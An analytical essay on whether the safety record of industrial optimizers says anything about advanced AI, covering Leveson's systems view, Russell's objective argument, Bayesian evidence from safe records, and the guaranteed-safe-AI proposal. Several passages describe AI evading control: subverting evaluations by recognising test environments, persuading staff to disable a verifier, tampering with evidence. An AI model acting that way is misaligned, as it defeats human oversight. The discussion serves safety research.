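Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system rather than of any one component. An engineer can test whether a valve is reliable by examining it alone, but whether it makes the plant safe depends on what it is connected to, who operates it and how the company manages its operators. In her view, an accident can happen even when every component does what its designers intended, because the components interact in a way nobody planned for.

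Plenty of equipment was broken in the 2005 accidents, but they also fit her argument. At Texas City the relief valves opened and passed the liquid to a drum that could not hold it. At Buncefield the fire alarm started the pump as designed. The investigations also identified budget cuts and poor oversight at BP, and overworked supervisors and weak fault reporting at Buncefield. On this view, it makes little sense to call an optimizer safe or unsafe without describing the plant around it.

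Even under this argument, some components matter more than others because they rely on the protection around them much more often. Suppose a gauge like the one at Buncefield sticks from time to time, and one time in twenty the tank is nearly full when it does. If the gauge sticks every week, the site needs the independent switch two or three times a year, but if it sticks once a year, the site needs the switch only once in twenty years. If the switch is faulty at both sites, the first is likely to have a spill within months, while the second might run for decades without one.

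The same comparison works for optimizers as long as everything else stays the same, but Leveson's view gives a reason to doubt that it will. A more reliable gauge might lead supervisors to check the tank less often, and a steadier controller might lead managers to raise production. The better component would then cause fewer emergencies, but the plant would become less able to cope with emergencies from other causes.

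### Steadier control and the loss of margin

People use up safety margins even without software. Fuel throughput at Buncefield had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, and the shortage of tank space sometimes led supervisors to fill tanks past the high-level alarm, and occasionally past the alarm above it. At Texas City, operators routinely ran the tower above the 50% level in the procedure, and once the level had passed the first alarm, that alarm could not warn them of any further rise.

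An optimizer with a profit objective does this in normal operation. The usual defence is that tighter control keeps the process within its limit. In the earlier furnace example, cutting the temperature swing from ±10°C to ±3°C lets the company raise the setpoint from 490 to 497°C without exceeding the 500°C limit.

That defence holds for variation the controller can manage. But suppose the temperatures are spread evenly across each range, and a fault the controller can't control, such as a change in the fuel, adds 5°C to every temperature before anything can correct it.

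| Setpoint and swing (°C) | Range after the fault (°C) | Share of time above 500°C |
|---|---|---|
| 490 ± 10, old controller | 485–505 | 25% |
| 497 ± 3, new controller | 499–505 | 83% |
| 493 ± 3, new controller | 495–501 | 17% |

This example gives some support to both sides of the dispute. The furnace peaks at 505°C with either the old controller or the new one at 497°C, but with the new one it spends over three times as long above its limit. The change makes the furnace less safe if the danger comes from long exposure, as when hot metal gradually weakens, but not if it comes from a brief peak.

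In the third row, the furnace runs at 493°C, which is hotter than under the old controller, so the company still gains some production, and the fault does less harm than before. The new controller created 7°C of room, and the company chooses how much of it to use for production and how much to keep as margin.

Operators may also have less time to respond. Suppose a fault heats the furnace by 1°C a minute and serious damage begins at 510°C. If the fault starts at the average temperature, operators have 20 minutes when that average is 490°C and 13 minutes when it is 497°C. If it starts at the 500°C peak, they have 10 minutes in both cases.

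The higher setpoint is also safe only while the better controller is running. If that controller switches itself off and the old one takes over with the setpoint still at 497°C, the temperature will again swing 10°C above and below the setpoint, and the furnace can reach 507°C without any other fault. The old controller would have to lower the setpoint as soon as it took over, and the furnace would still need time to cool.

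## What these records can show in arguments about AI risk

An optimizer that reduces a furnace's safety margin to raise production does on a small scale what some researchers fear far more capable AI systems might do. If an objective leaves out something people care about, a strong optimizer may sacrifice that thing for a slightly better score. The long safe record of industrial optimizers is reassuring only to the extent that dangerous optimizers in the same plants would have been unlikely to produce the same record.

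### Why stronger optimization could make failures likely

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He added that if people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad for them.

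Suppose the objective for a server hall counts only electricity use. Removing moisture from the air uses electricity, so the optimizer will stop doing it, and the humidity will rise as far as the weather and the equipment allow. The higher humidity is a side effect of saving electricity, since the objective doesn't reward damp air itself.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a machine whose objective includes only J of the L attributes of the world that people value. They prove that if the objective rises with every attribute it includes, and the optimization settles at some state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could lower an omitted attribute further, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and get a higher score. However, the optimization may never settle, and the state where it does settle isn't necessarily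 bad.

Putting every attribute into the objective may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives conditions under which a machine's objective can be catastrophic even if it includes all the attributes people care about. In one simple example, the state that scores highest on the machine's objective is the worst one for people, and that state becomes almost certain as optimization gets stronger.

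In an invented example, a machine chooses among 1,000 plans. One plan is harmful and scores 1, and the other 999 are harmless and score 0. The machine picks each plan with a probability proportional to e^(k × score), where k is the strength of optimization.

| Strength k | Chance of the harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 96% |

A strong optimizer would choose the harmful plan almost every time, even if a weak one would probably fail to find it. Strong optimization can therefore turn a conceivable failure into a likely one.

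Russell's claim is about unconstrained variables, so a safe record in heavily constrained plants doesn't contradict it. The EXL-50U policy, whose reward left out vertical stability, is a mild case of the problem he describes, and a separate loop kept the plasma stable.

### The reply from engineering experience

The counter-argument to Russell's is that predictive controllers have pushed refineries towards their most profitable limits since 1973, apparently without causing the kind of disaster his argument might lead one to expect. The simplest version is that the optimizers themselves are safe, but the trips and relief valves may be what prevented disasters. A more careful version is that engineers kept the refineries safe, so people know how to use strong optimizers safely.

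In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a position close to the careful version. They recommend many of the same safeguards, though they don't rely on the record of cooling programs or refineries: fail-safes, circuit breakers, redundant parts and checks on proposed actions. They would also give each system access only to what its task requires. They observe that when a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow tools for the fast parts while people keep control of the whole.

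One argument against having a person approve every action is that the reviewer will start approving actions without checking them, or the company will lose out to a less careful competitor. Google's experience partly fits this prediction, since its data-centre operators found it too much work to carry out the cooling program's advice by hand.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reinforcement learning on a single objective over a long period is notorious for producing unwanted behaviour, but they expect agents built this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. They also accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing, and propose to stop capable systems from gaining too much power. So they can agree with much of Russell's argument about objectives and still doubt that anyone would put such an optimizer in a position to cause a catastrophe.

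The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very fast AI progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It agrees that such controls are valuable while AI systems are close to human ability, and thinks they might work indefinitely if the systems never got much better. But it expects AI to improve far beyond human ability, and compares the situation to that of an intelligence agency with excellent computer security, which still has to worry about whether its own employees are working for the enemy. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, and argues that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual.

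Much of this dispute is about whether the system can look for gaps in its safeguards. A refinery optimizer can drive a column to its limits, but its model doesn't include trip wiring, passwords or supervisors, so it can't plan around them and could get past a safeguard only by accident. A general agent's model may include all of these. Decades of experience with refinery optimizers therefore provide little evidence about how well the same safeguards would work against such an agent.

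### What a safe record does to the odds

Call an optimizer benign if it would seldom cause harm even without its safety envelope, and dangerous if it often would. By Bayes' rule, a safe record changes the odds between these two possibilities as follows:

odds after = odds before × (chance of a safe record if benign ÷ chance of a safe record if dangerous)

Suppose a strong envelope gives a benign optimizer a 99% chance of a safe record and a dangerous one a 95% chance. The ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or 1.04. Someone who began with even odds should now be 51% confident that the optimizer is benign, which is almost no change. With weaker envelopes, the same record is much better evidence:

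| Envelope | Safe record if benign | Safe record if dangerous | Ratio | Confidence in "benign", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 51% |
| Moderate | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| Very weak | 90% | 5% | 18 | 95% |

These probabilities are invented, but the pattern is general. The better the envelope protects the plant, the less we can learn about the optimizer from the plant's safe record. An accident under the strong envelope would be more informative than the safe record. Its probability is 1% with a benign optimizer and 5% with a dangerous one, so it would cut confidence that the optimizer is benign from 50% to 17%.

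The industrial record covers thousands of plants, and small pieces of evidence from each add up if the plants are independent. A ratio of about 1.04 in each of 100 plants multiplies to about 62, which would raise the confidence from 50% to 98%. But if a dangerous optimizer had a 98.5% chance of producing a safe record, instead of 95%, the ratios would multiply to only 1.7. Nobody knows this chance precisely enough to choose between the two figures, because nobody has run deliberately dangerous optimizers in 100 refineries. The combined evidence also covers only ordinary predictive controllers, so a different kind of optimizer needs its own record.

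Counts of how often the safety envelope had to intervene would usually distinguish the two cases better, though few operators publish them. Even those counts would fail to identify a system that behaves well only during tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) warns that a system might detect features found only in the test environment and subvert the evaluation. If a dangerous system did this perfectly, its test record would look exactly like a benign system's, and the likelihood ratio would be 1 however long the test lasted. The cooling and refinery programs give no sign of such behaviour, and their models covered little beyond the plant.

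### How much a longer record helps

A record without failures also puts a ceiling on the failure rate. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is about 26% per trial for 10 trials and about 0.3% for 1,000. When the number of trials, n, is large, the bound is close to 3 divided by n, so a record has to be ten times as long to support a bound one-tenth as large.

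Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. But the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about three per million miles, and lowering that bound to one would take about three million miles without an intervention. They add that the inference may not hold if conditions change, for example if people start to drive more aggressively around such cars.

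The cooling trials are much shorter than this. The program ran for about 90 days in total at the two Trane sites. If each day counted as an independent trial and none had an accident, the upper bound on the accident rate would be 3.3% a day, or about one accident a month. The program made thousands of decisions in that time, but decisions in the same mild week are not independent trials. It also retrained daily, so the record covers a series of slightly different optimizers.

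The bound applies to the plant with its envelope in place. Suppose a plant has run 1,000 trials without an accident and its envelope stops 99 out of 100 dangerous commands. The upper bound on the accident rate is then 0.3%, but the optimizer could be issuing dangerous commands in up to 30% of trials.

### Tasks that never enter the record

Companies usually choose to use control optimizers for tasks whose limits can be written down. Engineers can measure and restrict the temperatures, flows and pressures in a chiller plant, but even there the building managers struggled to list every limit. It would be much harder to write limits for a program that negotiates contracts or advises a government.

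The record could understate the risk of optimizers if companies use them only where engineers can write down good limits. Suppose optimizers could take on 1,000 tasks. In 200 of them, engineers can write down good limits, and the chance of a serious failure is 1%. In the other 800, they can't, and the chance is 30%. If companies use optimizers only for the first 200, they should expect two failures, and the 1% failure rate in the record would be accurate for those tasks. Across all 1,000, they should expect 242 failures, or about 24%.

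Narayanan and Kapoor see careful selection as a reason for optimism. They argue that a system has to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusts it with important decisions, and that a system that took commands too literally would fail those early tests. They note that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because developers could expand real-world testing only as fast as safety allowed.

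If companies keep selecting in this way, selection is a safeguard. But one of the essay's own examples shows that early tests can miss serious faults. The health-software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, yet in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

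The AI Futures Project doubts that caution will continue to limit adoption. It expects the most aggressive users to set the pace, and argues that people can easily adopt general-purpose AI without an institution's approval. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization's slow adoption process. Cautious companies' choices about which systems to adopt therefore offer little protection against deliberate misuse.

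AI agents acted outside their intended test environments in 2026, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that similar incidents could go unreported.

### A proposal to build the envelope for advanced AI

If the envelope accounts for much of this safety record, one response is to build something like it around more capable systems. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Russell, propose this and call it "guaranteed safe AI". In their design, a world model predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

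In the server-hall example, the world model is the one-line rule for the next temperature, and the specification is "at most 27°C". The verifier is the calculation that rejects one unit of cooling at 26°C. The proposal would extend the same three parts to tasks ranging from translating computer code to designing ways to stabilize the climate.

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't provide strong enough assurance, and they compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later helped cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. To establish that rate by counting alone, engineers would have had to watch about 750 bridges for ten years without seeing a collapse.

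The proposal also includes safeguards that plant engineers would recognize. While the AI system runs, monitors check for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trusted backup can take over if they find any. Operators can also approve the system for a limited period, after which it has to pass verification again or move to a safe mode.

Limiting the period helps because the model behind the safety proof could be wrong at any step. If the verifier has proved that the system is safe according to the model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the chance of staying safe for n steps is at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is 99% over 10 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Verifying again helps only if people use the pause to correct the model. Otherwise the next period carries the same risk.

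### How the conditions hold up for a general agent

The safety guarantee for a plant depended on an accurate model and sensors, enough power to correct a problem, a safe state that the plant could reach, limits that covered the real hazards, and a filter that the optimizer couldn't bypass. Each of these is harder to provide for an agent that can write any message or program.

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the agent could produce 10^400 different sequences of 100 words, compared with about 100,000 candidate actions at each step in the Trane trials. A verifier only has to check the action the agent proposes, so the main obstacle is predicting how people and other software will respond to it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a set of possible human reactions and requiring safety under every one. That would avoid having to predict a person's exact reaction, but a broad set might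 rule out almost everything useful, because nearly any message could do harm if the model lets its reader respond in any way.

They argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. But such a system's model might not be accurate enough for a verifier. The system only has to find one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to rule out harm from every action it approves.

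Engineers prove useful facts about particular programs, even though no procedure can decide for every program whether it is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues use this limit to argue that verifying a superintelligent system is impossible in principle, because it could run any program. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, replies that similar reasoning would make all programs unpredictable, even one that only prints a harmless sentence and stops. A filter can also reject any action it can't prove safe, so it doesn't have to decide every case, although it may reject many harmless actions.

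Writing the limits is probably harder still. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, engineers routinely write safety specifications when they design automatic controllers, but the task gets harder as an AI system's work becomes more open-ended. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a definition of harm, and whether advice is harmful may depend on facts about the person who follows it. Designers could use something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints. That could bring Russell's problem into the safety specification, because a measure that tracks harm well in normal use may stop doing so once a strong optimizer works to improve it.

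Measurement is a related difficulty. A thermometer can show that the hall is too hot, but no instrument measures whether an adviser has misled a client. If the verifier relies on the agent's own account, the agent can influence the evidence used to judge it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using sensors that are proven to reveal tampering. These would protect readings from interference, but they would not help with a harm that nobody knows how to measure.

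The backup system needs enough power to undo or contain what the agent has started. Cooling can bring an overly warm data hall back within its temperature limit, but nobody can recall a dangerous recipe once thousands of people have copied it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making actions reversible where possible. If an action can't be reversed, the safeguard has to act before it happens, and there may be no safe state afterwards. Switching off the agent can also be unsafe, as with a self-driving car in traffic.

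The last condition is that the agent must not be able to alter or avoid the verifier. The proposal meets this condition in principle by letting no output reach the world without the verifier's approval. Hardware can still undermine a proof about the software running on it, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems this way. They propose extending the proofs to chips and sensors. An agent that understood its surroundings might also persuade a person to switch the verifier off, so the proof would have to cover the staff and their procedures.

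Critics doubt that the approach can deliver such guarantees soon. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that it only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. He would rather focus on identifying specific threats directly. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* recommends extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term, citing practical limits that engineers have known for decades. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the proposal, calls these the two most substantive critiques.

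The original paper partly anticipates Hatfield-Dodds. It points out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit so that outsiders can challenge them. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they can still be wrong. If the model leaves out an important effect, the verifier can approve a harmful action even when the proof is valid.

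The proposal looks more practical for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine resembles a cooling plant more than a general agent, because it has one kind of output and engineers can check each order against a list before it starts. The guarantee would not cover a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to add to the list.
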